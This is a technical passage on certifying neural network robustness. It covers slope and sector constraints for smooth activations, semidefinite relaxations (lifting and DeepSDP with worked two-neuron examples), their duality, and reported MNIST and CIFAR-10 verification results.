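| Slope | (z − z′ − α(v − v′))(z − z′ − β(v − v′)) ≤ 0 | Narrow intervals, and pairs of neurons |
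| Bounded values | (z − z_min)(z_max − z) ≥ 0 | Flat parts of the curve |
| Several sectors | The slope inequality at several fixed points (v′, z′) | Wide intervals |

The sector inequality forces z = 0 at v = 0, but the sigmoid equals 1/2 there, so the inequality does not apply to it directly. Subtracting 1/2 from the sigmoid's output gives a function that lies in the sector with slopes 0 and 1/4.

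When (v′, z′) is a known point on the curve, the slope inequality confines a single neuron to a wedge that opens from that point. The same inequality is the coupling constraint from the previous section when (v′, z′) belongs to another neuron.

For the sigmoid, Fazlyab and colleagues give the slope range as [0, 1], which is valid but four times too wide. The derivative of the sigmoid is z(1 − z), where z is its output. This is largest at z = 1/2, so the slopes lie in [0, 1/4]. Suppose the pre-activations of two sigmoid neurons differ by 1. The wider range limits the difference between their outputs to 1, which adds no information because all sigmoid outputs lie between 0 and 1. The tighter range limits the difference to 0.25, and the largest possible difference is 0.245.

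Intersecting several sectors helps when the interval is wide or unknown. Fazlyab and colleagues show tanh enclosed by three sectors. One such description uses sectors through the points on the curve at v′ = −1, 0 and 1. Every chord of tanh through the origin has a slope between 0 and 1. Every chord through (1, 0.762) has a slope between 0 and 0.817, and by symmetry so does every chord through (−1, −0.762). At v = 2, the sector through the origin allows outputs from 0 to 2, and adding the other two narrows this range to 0.762 to 1.58. The bound z ≤ 1 then removes most of the remaining range above the true output, 0.964.

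### Tanh on a saturated interval

A neuron is saturated when its pre-activation lies where the curve is almost flat. Suppose bounds on the earlier layers place a tanh neuron's pre-activation in [2, 3]. Its output then lies between tanh 2 = 0.964 and tanh 3 = 0.995, a range of only 0.031.

The first way to use the interval is to narrow the sector. The ratio tanh(v)/v falls from 0.482 at v = 2 to 0.332 at v = 3, so the graph over this interval lies between the lines z = 0.332v and z = 0.482v. These lines allow outputs from 0.663 to 0.964 at v = 2 and from 0.995 to 1.446 at v = 3. Over the whole interval they allow outputs from 0.663 to 1.446, a range about 25 times as wide as the true range of tanh.

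The second way uses local slopes. Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, take α and β to be the smallest and largest derivative over the neuron's own interval. The derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh²(v), which falls from 0.0707 at v = 2 to 0.0099 at v = 3, so every chord over that interval has a slope between those two values. Their constraint compares the neuron at two inputs, and fixing one point at (2, 0.964) makes it a constraint on a single input. At v = 3, the output must then lie between 0.964 + 0.0099 = 0.974 and 0.964 + 0.0707 = 1.035.

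Tanh is increasing, so its outputs on [2, 3] cannot exceed tanh 3. Adding this bound narrows the range at v = 3 to [0.974, 0.995].

| Constraints on tanh over [2, 3] | Outputs allowed at v = 3 |
|---|---|
| Sector through the origin | 0.995 to 1.446 |
| Slopes from the point at v = 2 | 0.974 to 1.035 |
| Slopes and value bound | 0.974 to 0.995 |

A better choice of slopes also raises the lower end. The chord from (2, 0.964) to (3, 0.995) has slope 0.031. Because tanh bends downwards on this interval, no other chord from (2, 0.964) to the graph within it is flatter. Raising the wedge's minimum slope from 0.0099 to 0.031 makes its lower side pass through the true value at v = 3. The wider range of slopes is still needed when neither endpoint of the chord is fixed.

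The sector is loose here because both of its lines must pass through the origin, and no such line is nearly flat at a height near 1. Even on [5, 6], the local sector allows an output of 1.2 at v = 6, an error of 0.2, while the slope constraint anchored at v = 5 confines the output to a range narrower than 0.0002. Saturated neurons therefore need constraints anchored on the interval where they operate, which requires good bounds on the pre-activation. Hashemi and colleagues get these bounds by enclosing each activation between two straight lines and carrying those lines forward layer by layer.

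Fazlyab and colleagues' formula for the local sector of tanh returns the two slopes in reverse order when the interval is negative. On [−3, −2], for example, it gives α = 0.482 and β = 0.332. Swapping α and β doesn't change the sector inequality, so the certificate remains valid, but a program that checks for α ≤ β would reject the constraint. *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2025) treats negative and positive intervals separately and gets the order right in both.

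A more serious error can arise when a constraint couples two neurons. If one tanh neuron has the input interval [2, 3] and another has [−3, −2], each has local slopes in [0.0099, 0.0707], but the chord between the points at v = 2 and v = −2 has slope 0.482. A coupling constraint that used the neurons' own slope range would exclude values that the real network takes, and could produce a false certificate. The slope range must cover the smallest interval that contains both input intervals, here [−3, 3], where slopes range from 0.0099 to 1.

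### Activations that are not monotone

Fazlyab and colleagues write that all commonly used activations are gradients of convex functions, and deduce that they are slope-restricted. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) similarly states that every activation used in deep learning has a smallest slope of at least 0. In one dimension, a differentiable function is convex exactly when its derivative never decreases, so the first claim amounts to saying that every common activation is nondecreasing. That holds for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, but fails for two activations in wide use:

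GELU(v) = vΦ(v), SiLU(v) = v/(1 + e⁻ᵛ),

where Φ(v) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most v. GELU equals −0.045 at v = −2 and −0.159 at v = −1, so it falls as v rises between them. The chord there has slope −0.113, and the ReLU's coupling constraint, which assumes slopes between 0 and 1, excludes this pair of points.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) finds the slope range of GELU by differentiating twice. The first derivative is Φ(v) + vφ(v), where Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density, and the second is φ(v)(2 − v²). The slope is therefore largest at v = √2, where it equals 1.1289. The slopes at v and −v sum to 1, so the smallest slope is 1 − 1.1289 = −0.1289, at v = −√2.

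The same steps work for SiLU. The derivative of SiLU is σ(v) + vσ(v)(1 − σ(v)), where σ is the sigmoid. Setting the second derivative to zero gives v·tanh(v/2) = 2. The solutions are v = ±2.399, where the slopes are 1.0998 and −0.0998.

| | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| Slope range | [−0.1289, 1.1289] | [−0.0998, 1.0998] |
| Lowest output | −0.170, at v = −0.75 | −0.278, at v = −1.28 |
| Sector | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |

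GELU and SiLU are not monotone, but they still satisfy the sector constraint z(z − v) ≤ 0, where v is the input and z is the output. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) writes ReLU, GELU and SiLU as z = v·g(v), where the gate g is nondecreasing and takes values between 0 and 1. The constraint follows because z(z − v) = v²g(g − 1) ≤ 0. The gate also gives a simple local sector on any interval [l, u], since z/v lies between g(l) and g(u) wherever the interval lies relative to zero. For GELU on [−1, 1], the bounding slopes are Φ(−1) ≈ 0.159 and Φ(1) ≈ 0.841.

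The two linear ReLU constraints, z ≥ 0 and z ≥ v, fail for GELU and SiLU. For example, GELU(−1) is negative, and GELU(1) = 0.841 is less than 1. Lowering both bounds by a small constant makes them valid. Both functions satisfy f(v) − v = f(−v), so z and z − v have the same minimum. For GELU this gives z ≥ −0.17 and z ≥ v − 0.17, and for SiLU the constant is 0.279.

Coupling also remains valid if it uses the wider slope range. The general slope constraint of Fazlyab and colleagues permits a negative α, but software that assumes α = 0 does not. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) notes that an earlier Lipschitz method with that restriction could not handle SiLU or leaky ReLU, and extends the method to general slope ranges. Any rounding must widen the slope range. For GELU, an upper slope of 1.12 would exclude slopes that occur near v = √2, whereas 1.13 is safe.

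Monotone activations can also fall outside the stated ranges. Fazlyab and colleagues place ELU, which equals v for v ≥ 0 and a(eᵛ − 1) for v < 0, in the sector [0, 1] for every a > 0. With a = 2, the output at v = −0.1 is −0.190, but the sector only allows values from −0.1 to 0 there. The stated range is correct only for a ≤ 1.

### Linear bounds for general activations

Bound propagation encloses an activation between two lines instead. On [2, 3], where tanh is concave, the chord between the endpoints bounds it from below and any tangent bounds it from above. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses the tangent at the midpoint. The lines are then at most 0.0093 apart, whereas the anchored slope constraint alone gives a width of 0.061 at v = 3.

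Keeping every tangent instead of just one gives the smallest convex region around the curve. *Convex and Concave Envelopes of Artificial Neural Network Activation Functions* (Wilhelm, Wang and Stuber, 2022) constructs such regions for the common activations. These regions are the smooth counterpart of the triangle relaxation. A semidefinite program can include the same lines and also represent products of different neurons' values, which separate lines for each neuron cannot.

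Curves that bend both ways, or that have no published case analysis, need a more general recipe. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) fixes any slope m and shifts the line until it lies above the curve. The smallest valid offset is the maximum of f(v) − mv over the interval, and the minimum gives the lower line. Every slope yields a valid bound, so an optimiser can adjust m to tighten the bound on the network's output. For GELU on [−1, 1] with m = 0.5, the difference f(v) − 0.5v is smallest at v = 0, where it is 0, and largest at the ends, where it is 0.341. Hence

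0.5v ≤ GELU(v) ≤ 0.5v + 0.341.

At v = 0, these lines allow any output up to 0.341, while the local sector allows only 0. At v = 1, the lines allow 0.5 to 0.841, and the sector allows 0.159 to 0.841. The region that satisfies both descriptions has half the area of either one. It is not convex, so a linear program cannot use it directly, but a semidefinite program can include both descriptions as constraints.

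Linear inequalities can also involve several neurons at once. In *Convex Hull Approximation for Activation Functions*, Ma, Wang and Bai (2025) use such inequalities to enclose the joint graph of a group of neurons, for activations that include sigmoid and tanh. On a benchmark of 100 samples, their constraints raised the number verified from under 10 with single-neuron bounds to over 40, and verified up to 20 more samples than PRIMA, an earlier multi-neuron method. According to the abstract, the method can finish a sample within a minute on residual networks with 22,000 neurons.

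### Branching on a smooth activation

Branch-and-bound still works for smooth activations, but one split doesn't remove all of a neuron's relaxation error. GELU is convex between −√2 and √2, so on [−1, 1] the chord bounds it from above and any tangent bounds it from below. The area between the chord and the tangent at the midpoint is 0.683. Splitting the interval at 0 and using a new chord and midpoint tangent on each half reduces the total area to 0.150. The same split would leave no error for a ReLU.

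The best place to split an interval also varies. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GenBaB, which searches for good split points before verification. For every pair of interval ends on a grid, it finds and stores the point that leaves the least area between the bounding lines. During verification, it looks up the closest entry. To choose which neuron to split, it estimates the new output bound for each candidate from linear bounds it has already computed. GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN.

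Shi and colleagues tested it on networks trained to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with ε = 1/255. They removed images that basic bound propagation certified and images on which an attack succeeded, then kept 100 per network. They allowed 300 seconds per image.

| Network (layers × neurons per layer) | Verified without branching | Verified with branching |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4 × 100 | 28 | 58 |
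| Sigmoid, 6 × 200 | 39 | 50 |
| Tanh, 4 × 100 | 25 | 49 |
| Tanh, 6 × 100 | 6 | 10 |
| GELU, 4 × 100 | 44 | 82 |
| GELU, 4 × 500 | 27 | 39 |

These counts leave out the easy images, so they understate the share of all images that the tool can certify. The gain still falls quickly as network size increases. The choice of splitting point also mattered less in the larger GELU network. In the 4 × 100 network, always splitting in the middle verified 74 images, compared with 82 for the precomputed points. In the 4 × 500 network, the two methods verified 36 and 39.

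Branching helped less on several networks for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For a 6 × 100 tanh network with ε = 0.006, the tool verified 65 of 100 images with or without branching, although the attack results suggest that up to 94 might be robust. Shi and colleagues attribute such cases to initial bounds that were too loose, possibly because these networks had no robustness training.

Splitting would tighten quadratic constraints in the same way, since a narrower interval has a narrower slope range. A tanh neuron on [−3, 3] has slopes from 0.0099 to 1, but on the piece [2, 3] its slopes are at most 0.0707. It is less clear from experiments how much this improves the results of a semidefinite program. Fazlyab and colleagues describe constraints for many activations but tested only ReLU networks. Hashemi and colleagues tested tanh networks, but they bounded Lipschitz constants rather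 than margins.

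## Building the semidefinite program and reading off a bound

The next step is to compute an upper bound U on an output, or equivalently a lower bound on a margin, from the quadratic constraints on the layers and the perturbation set. Raghunathan and colleagues do this by lifting, which adds a variable for each product of two neurons and relaxes the set of values these variables can take. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, use the S-procedure, which searches for multipliers that prove the bound, and call their program DeepSDP. The two programs are duals of each other, apart from some differences in the constraints they include.

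The network with two hidden neurons is enough to show both constructions. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1], and the aim is to maximise z₁ + z₂, where z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

### Lifting products into a matrix

Lifting starts by collecting the neurons and the number 1 in a vector, w = (1, x₁, x₂, z₁, z₂), and forming the matrix P = wwᵀ. Each entry of P is the product of two entries of w. Raghunathan and colleagues label the entries by these products, so P[x₁z₂] is the entry for x₁ times z₂, and P[z₁] is the entry for 1 times z₁. The matrix is symmetric, so it has 15 distinct entries.

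A constraint that is quadratic in the neurons is linear in the entries of P. For example, z₁² = z₁(x₁ + x₂) becomes P[z₁²] = P[x₁z₁] + P[x₂z₁]. The full program is to maximise P[z₁] + P[z₂] subject to:

- P[x₁²] ≤ 1 and P[x₂²] ≤ 1, for the box;
- P[z₁] ≥ 0, P[z₁] ≥ P[x₁] + P[x₂] and P[z₁²] = P[x₁z₁] + P[x₂z₁], for the first ReLU;
- P[z₂] ≥ 0, P[z₂] ≥ P[x₁] − P[x₂] and P[z₂²] = P[x₁z₂] − P[x₂z₂], for the second ReLU;
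- P[1] = 1 and P ⪰ 0.

If P also had to equal the rank-one matrix wwᵀ for some vector w, the program would be the original problem in different notation. The relaxation drops that requirement and keeps P ⪰ 0, as in the one-variable example in the first section, so its maximum is at least the true maximum.

Making the problem convex need not reduce accuracy. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* gives an exact convex formulation that requires the matrix P to be completely positive, meaning that it is a sum of products uuᵀ where each vector u has no negative entries. Optimising over such matrices is intractable in general, so practical relaxations use weaker conditions such as P ⪰ 0.

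For a deeper network, w contains the input and the outputs of every hidden layer, and each layer contributes the same three constraints per neuron. For an MNIST network with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, the matrix P has 1,135 rows and 644,680 distinct entries.

Raghunathan and colleagues also bound the square of each hidden neuron that feeds another hidden layer. If the neuron's output z lies between l and u, then

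P[z²] ≤ (l + u)P[z] − lu.

The program has a finite maximum without these constraints, but in their MNIST experiments it then left more than 90% of the test inputs uncertified. They computed l and u with interval arithmetic. The recursion printed in their paper omits the ReLU step, so it gives limits on the pre-activation, which can be wrong for the output. For example, if a neuron's pre-activation lies in [−3, −1], its output is 0, but with l = −3 and u = −1 the constraint becomes 0 ≤ −3. The program would then have no feasible point, and software that doesn't check for this could wrongly report a proof. Replacing negative limits with 0 before using them as output limits avoids the error.

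### The two-neuron bound by hand

In the first section, checking the four on-off cases gave the true maximum of 2, and summing the triangles' upper bounds, zᵢ ≤ (vᵢ + 2)/2, gave a bound of 3.

Raghunathan and colleagues describe a geometric picture that leads to the semidefinite program's exact value. Every positive semidefinite matrix is a table of dot products, so a feasible P corresponds to vectors e, x₁, x₂, z₁ and z₂. The constraint P[1] = 1 makes e a unit vector. P[z₁] is the dot product z₁·e, and P[x₁²] is the squared length of x₁. The box constraints therefore limit x₁ and x₂ to length at most 1.

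Let v₁ = x₁ + x₂ and v₂ = x₁ − x₂, now as vectors. The ReLU equality becomes z₁·(z₁ − v₁) = 0, so z₁ is perpendicular to z₁ − v₁. By Thales' theorem, z₁ lies on the sphere that has the vector v₁ as a diameter. The centre of this sphere is v₁/2 and its radius is |v₁|/2, so the largest possible value of z₁·e is (v₁·e + |v₁|)/2. The same holds for z₂. Since v₁ + v₂ = 2x₁, adding the two bounds gives

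P[z₁] + P[z₂] ≤ P[x₁] + (|v₁| + |v₂|)/2.

The squared lengths are

|v₁|² = P[x₁²] + 2P[x₁x₂] + P[x₂²],
|v₂|² = P[x₁²] − 2P[x₁x₂] + P[x₂²].

Their sum is 2P[x₁²] + 2P[x₂²], which is at most 4. Two numbers whose squares add up to at most 4 have a sum of at most 2√2, and P[x₁] is at most 1. The bound is therefore 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414.

The program attains this value when x₁ = e and x₂ is a unit vector perpendicular to e. The corresponding matrix, rounded to three decimals, satisfies every constraint.

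| | 1 | x₁ | x₂ | z₁ | z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.207 | 1.207 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.207 | 1.207 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| z₁ | 1.207 | 1.207 | 0.5 | 1.707 | 1.207 |
| z₂ | 1.207 | 1.207 | −0.5 | 1.207 | 1.707 |

For example, the constraint on the first ReLU requires P[z₁²] = P[x₁z₁] + P[x₂z₁], which holds because 1.707 = 1.207 + 0.5. The matrix has rank two, so it does not come from any single input.

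The classifier from the first section gave class A the constant score c = 2.5 and class B the score z₁ + z₂. The triangle bound on its margin was −0.5, which left the input undecided. The semidefinite bound is 2.5 − 2.414 = 0.086, which certifies it. With c = 2.2, the true margin would still be at least 0.2, but the semidefinite bound would be negative.

### Where the improvement comes from

The bound improves from 3 to 2.414 because the product x₁x₂ appears in |v₁|² with a plus sign and in |v₂|² with a minus sign. |v₁| can reach 2 if P[x₁x₂] = 1, and |v₂| can reach 2 if P[x₁x₂] = −1. If the product could take a different value for each neuron, both lengths could equal 2 and the bound would be 1 + (2 + 2)/2 = 3, the same as the triangle relaxation's. But both neurons share the matrix entry P[x₁x₂], so lengthening one vector shortens the other.

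The constraint on x₂² is just as necessary, because without it both vectors could grow without limit. The remaining gap arises because P[x₂²] can be larger than the square of P[x₂]. The optimal matrix has P[x₂] = 0 and P[x₂²] = 1, while a real input with x₂ = 0 has x₂² = 0. If P[x₂²] were limited to at most s, with s between 0 and 1, the same derivation would give the bound 1 + √(1 + s). This equals the true maximum, 2, at s = 0 and rises to 2.414 at s = 1. More generally, Raghunathan and colleagues observe that the relaxation is tighter when constraints keep the squared entries small.

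One can also see the coupling at a fixed input. At x = (0.5, 0.5), the true outputs are z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0. The triangle relaxation allows any z₁ in [1, 1.5] together with any z₂ in [0, 1]. The semidefinite program keeps z₁ ≥ 1 and z₂ ≥ 0 but adds

(z₁ − 0.5)² + z₂² ≤ 1.

This removes the corner (1.5, 1), where the triangle's sum is 2.5. The largest remaining sum is 0.5 + √2 ≈ 1.914.

For a single ReLU there is no second neuron to share a product with, and the triangle is at least as tight. Over a range [l, u], the semidefinite program gives the upper limit

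z ≤ (v + √((l + u)v − lu))/2.

This curve meets the triangle's upper edge at both ends of the range. On a symmetric range such as [−2, 2], the curve and the edge coincide, which is why treating the neurons separately gave 3 above. On [−1, 3], the curve allows z = 0.866 at v = 0, while the edge allows only 0.75.

*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) calls the triangle a single-neuron relaxation because it ignores the dependence between neurons. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) reports that the resulting bounds are inherently limited, which earlier researchers called the convex relaxation barrier. The two-neuron network shows that a semidefinite program can get past this barrier, though its bound is still not exact.

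### Searching for a proof with the S-procedure

The S-procedure proves one quadratic inequality from others. Here, the inequality to prove is z₁ + z₂ ≤ U. The known inequalities are the constraints on the box and the ReLUs, each with its own multiplier. DeepSDP writes everything as quadratic forms in the vector (x₁, x₂, z₁, z₂, 1) and adds three matrices:

- The input matrix M_in represents 2γ₁(1 − x₁²) + 2γ₂(1 − x₂²), which is nonnegative throughout the box.
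- The activation matrix M_mid represents the layer constraints, with v = Wx + b substituted for the pre-activations. This is nonnegative for every true pair of inputs and outputs.
- The output matrix M_out represents 2(z₁ + z₂ − U), which should never be positive.

The program looks for multipliers that satisfy

M_in + M_mid + M_out ⪯ 0,

where ⪯ 0 means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. To see why this proves the bound, evaluate the sum at a true state of the network. The total is at most 0 and the first two terms are at least 0, so the third is at most 0, which gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ U. Since U enters the matrix linearly, the solver can minimise it together with the multipliers.

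In the example, the problem stays the same if x₂ changes sign and the two neurons swap places. The two ReLU equalities can therefore share one multiplier λ. Setting the other ReLU multipliers to zero gives this sum:

| | x₁ | x₂ | z₁ | z₂ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | −2γ₁ | 0 | λ | λ | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | −2γ₂ | λ | −λ | 0 |
| z₁ | λ | λ | −2λ | 0 | 1 |
| z₂ | λ | −λ | 0 | −2λ | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2(γ₁ + γ₂ − U) |

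A change of variables makes it possible to solve this by hand. Let p = z₁ + z₂ and q = z₁ − z₂. Minus half of the quadratic form is then

[γ₂x₂² − λx₂q + λq²/2] + [γ₁x₁² − λx₁p + λp²/2 − p + U − γ₁ − γ₂],

and the proof works if neither bracket can be negative. For positive λ, the first bracket is never negative exactly when γ₂ ≥ λ/2, so the best choice is γ₂ = λ/2. The second is smallest at p = x₁ + 1/λ. Substituting this value and then minimising over x₁, with g = γ₁ − λ/2 > 0, gives the condition

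U ≥ λ + 1/(2λ) + g + 1/(4g).

The first two terms add up to at least √2, with equality at λ = 1/√2. The last two add up to at least 1, with equality at g = 1/2, so the smallest provable U is again 1 + √2.

Rounded multipliers also give a valid proof. With λ = 0.7, γ₁ = 0.85 and γ₂ = 0.35, the condition holds for U = 2.4143, which still certifies the classifier with c = 2.5.

For a network with several layers, Fazlyab and colleagues stack the input and all hidden outputs in one vector **x**. A block matrix A contains the weights of every layer, so A**x** + b lists all the pre-activations, and a matrix B selects the hidden outputs. The network then satisfies B**x** = φ(A**x** + b). This equation has the same form as the one for a single layer, so the proof of the bound does not change.

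### How the two programs correspond

Both methods gave 1 + √2, and the reason is duality. Take any matrix P that is feasible for the lifted program, and any multipliers for which the DeepSDP sum M satisfies M ⪯ 0. P is a sum of matrices of the form uuᵀ, so the trace of MP (the sum of its diagonal entries) is a sum of terms uᵀMu, none of them positive. Half of this trace, written out for the example, gives

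P[z₁] + P[z₂] − U + λ(P[v₁z₁] − P[z₁²] + P[v₂z₂] − P[z₂²]) + γ₁(1 − P[x₁²]) + γ₂(1 − P[x₂²]) ≤ 0.

The term with λ is zero and the terms with γ₁ and γ₂ are nonnegative, so P[z₁] + P[z₂] ≤ U. The multipliers therefore bound the output for every lifted matrix, including those that no input can produce. With the same constraints, the S-procedure cannot prove an upper bound below the lifted maximum.

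In *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025) write out this correspondence for general ReLU networks and show that DeepSDP is the dual of a lifted program. They also show that the two programs have equal optimal values if both have optimal solutions and the set of optimal multipliers is bounded. If the values differ, a DeepSDP proof is still valid, but its bound may be looser than the lifted program's maximum.

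The original papers use different constraints. The table refers to the multi-layer program of Raghunathan and colleagues and to the local ReLU constraints of Fazlyab and colleagues.

| Constraint in the lifted program | Multiplier | Raghunathan and colleagues | Fazlyab and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| P[zᵢ²] = P[vᵢzᵢ] | λᵢ | Yes | Yes |
| P[zᵢ] ≥ P[vᵢ] | νᵢ | Yes | Yes, for neurons not known to be always inactive |
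| P[zᵢ] ≥ 0 | ηᵢ | Yes | Yes, for neurons not known to be always active |
| Box on the input | γⱼ | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on squares of hidden outputs | One per neuron | Yes | No |
| Coupling of neurons i and j | λᵢⱼ | No | Yes |
| Extra equalities for stable neurons | Free sign | No | Yes |

Each of the two published programs uses some constraints that the other lacks. Lifting and the S-procedure could each use either list of constraints, so comparing the programs means comparing their constraints rather than lifting with the S-procedure.

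Adding DeepSDP's extra constraints to the two-neuron example leaves the maximum at 1 + √2, because both neurons are unstable and the optimal lifted matrix already satisfies the coupling constraint. That constraint requires (z₁ − z₂)² ≤ (z₁ − z₂)(v₁ − v₂), and the matrix entries give 1 for the left side and 2 for the right. Fazlyab and colleagues likewise observed that coupling within a layer did not tighten their bounds.

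Feasible dual multipliers always give a valid bound, so a certificate should use them, whichever program the solver started from. A feasible lifted matrix that is not optimal has an objective value below the lifted maximum, and this value can be too small to bound the network. For example, the input (0, 0) gives a feasible matrix with objective value 0, although z₁ + z₂ can reach 2.

### The gap for random weights

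Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the semidefinite program's advantage over the triangle relaxation can grow with network size. They take one hidden layer with d inputs and m neurons, choose each weight to be +1 or −1 at random, and maximise the sum of the outputs over the box of radius 1 around the origin. The linear program built from the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of at least md/2. With high probability, the semidefinite program gives an upper bound of at most a constant times m√d + d√m.

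The linear program's bound follows directly from the triangle relaxation. Each pre-activation ranges over [−d, d], so at x = 0 the relaxation allows every neuron to output d/2. All m neurons can do this at once because the relaxation constrains each one separately.

For the semidefinite program, let T be the sum of the entries P[zᵢ²]. The ReLU equalities make T equal to the trace of W multiplied by the block of entries P[xⱼzᵢ]. Because P is positive semidefinite, this is at most ‖W‖√d√T, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Hence √T ≤ ‖W‖√d. For output weights c, the bound on the output is at most ‖c‖₂√T, which gives

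U ≤ √d · ‖W‖ · ‖c‖₂.

In the two-neuron network, all three factors equal √2, so this formula gives 2√2 ≈ 2.83. This bound is looser than the program's value of 2.414 but tighter than the triangle's 3. For a random matrix of signs, ‖W‖ is around √m + √d, and ‖c‖₂ = √m when all output weights are 1, which gives the stated growth.

The true maximum grows at the same rate as the semidefinite bound. At a random corner of the box, each neuron's average output is about 0.4√d, so the total is about 0.4m√d on average. Choosing each input's sign to match the sum of its outgoing weights gives a total of at least about 0.8d√m. For m = d = 100, the true maximum is at least about 800, the semidefinite bound is at most about 2,000, and the linear-programming bound is at least 5,000. On these networks, the semidefinite bound stays within a constant factor of the true maximum at any size, but the linear-programming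 bound does not.

### The 2018 results on MNIST

Raghunathan and colleagues tested their program on three fully connected MNIST networks with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. Two had a single hidden layer of 500 neurons. One of these had been trained in earlier work to have a small certified bound on its gradient, and the other to have good bounds from Wong and Kolter's linear relaxation. The third had hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons and was trained with attacks but no certificates. None of the three was trained with the new program in mind.

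The table gives the share of 1,000 test inputs that each method failed to certify. The first row gives the share of inputs on which a gradient attack succeeded. No sound method can certify these inputs.

| | Gradient-bound training | Linear-relaxation training | Attack training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Semidefinite program | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Linear program | 97% | 22% | 100% |
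| Gradient bound | 35% | 93% | Not applicable |

The linear program worked well only on the network trained for it. Raghunathan and colleagues explain this by counting unstable neurons, which are those that can switch between on and off. For a typical input, 20% of that network's hidden neurons were unstable, compared with 75% in the network trained with the gradient bound. Training had removed much of the error that the triangle relaxation would otherwise introduce. The semidefinite program did not depend on such training and slightly improved on the linear program even on the network trained for the linear program.

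On the attack-trained network, the semidefinite program certified 82% of the inputs and the linear program certified none. At least 9% of the inputs were vulnerable to attack, and the robustness of the other 9% remained unknown. The uncertified inputs tended to be closer to misclassification, with an average margin under attack of 1.2, compared with 4.5 for the certified inputs.

Linear relaxations may still be useful for this network despite the 100% failure rate. Both programs used ranges from interval arithmetic, which become loose in later layers, and the triangle's upper edge depends directly on those ranges, so tighter ranges would have helped the linear program. The semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per input, compared with 5 for the linear program. The 2018 results showed that a single semidefinite relaxation could certify networks trained in quite different ways, but only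 on small fully connected networks for MNIST.

### DeepSDP on random networks

Fazlyab and colleagues compared DeepSDP with Raghunathan and colleagues' program, Wong and Kolter's linear relaxation, and an exact mixed-integer solver. For each depth from one to five hidden layers, they generated 100 networks with ten inputs, one output, and random Gaussian weights and biases. They bounded each network's largest output over a box of radius 0.2. The table gives the average bounds.

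| Hidden layers | Exact | DeepSDP | Earlier semidefinite program | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 |
| 3 | – | 11.08 | 12.21 | 50.60 |
| 4 | – | 47.74 | 54.15 | 368.65 |
| 5 | – | 218.8 | 266.3 | 3004.9 |

With two hidden layers, the average DeepSDP bound was 24% above the exact average, the earlier semidefinite bound was 34% above it, and the linear bound was nearly four times as large as the exact value. The gap between the two semidefinite bounds grew with depth, with DeepSDP's average 1% lower than the earlier program's for one hidden layer and 18% lower for five. This pattern fits Fazlyab and colleagues' finding that coupling neurons in different layers helps, since a network with one hidden layer has no such pairs. But the programs also differ in their other constraints, so the table does not isolate the effect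 of coupling.

The exact column stops at two layers, so the methods can be ranked on deeper networks, but how loose their bounds are is unknown. DeepSDP's average grew more than fourfold with each layer after the second. Some of that growth may be real, because random weights can amplify a signal, and the rest is accumulated relaxation error.

Random networks are useful for comparing relaxations because nobody has trained them to favour one, but for the same reason they are a poor guide to how many inputs a method will certify in practice. These networks have a single output and no classes, so there is no certification threshold against which to judge a bound of 218.8. On a trained classifier, a bound 24% above the true maximum may suffice if the margin is large, but even a 1% error can prevent certification when the margin is close to zero. Training can also matter a lot, as in the MNIST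 results, where the linear program failed to certify 22% of the inputs on one network with 500 hidden neurons and 97% on another of the same size.

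## Judging how loose the bound is and tightening it

When a negative bound leaves an input undecided, an attack can put an upper limit on how loose the bound is. The smallest margin lies between the relaxation's bound and the margin at any permitted input the attack finds, so a better relaxation could raise the bound by at most the difference between those two values.

The solution to the semidefinite program gives an input to try. In the two-neuron example, where the program gives an upper bound of 2.414 on z₁ + z₂, the optimal matrix has P[x₁] = 1 and P[x₂] = 0. Running the network at (1, 0) gives 2, so the true maximum lies between 2 and 2.414. An exact solver would find the true maximum, but only on small networks.

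If the optimal P has rank one, it equals wwᵀ for an actual state w of the network, so the bound is exact. Checking the rank doesn't require an attack. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, counts a matrix as rank one if its largest eigenvalue is more than 1,000 times the second largest.

A higher rank does not prove that the bound is loose. On the box of radius 0.1 around (0.5, 0.2), both neurons are always active, and z₁ + z₂ reaches its maximum of 1.2 at x₁ = 0.6 with any x₂ from 0.1 to 0.3. The standard interior-point solvers converge to an optimal solution of the highest possible rank, so here they would return a mixture of these optima even though the bound is exact. For this reason, Zhang calls a relaxation tight only if the rank-one solution is unique.

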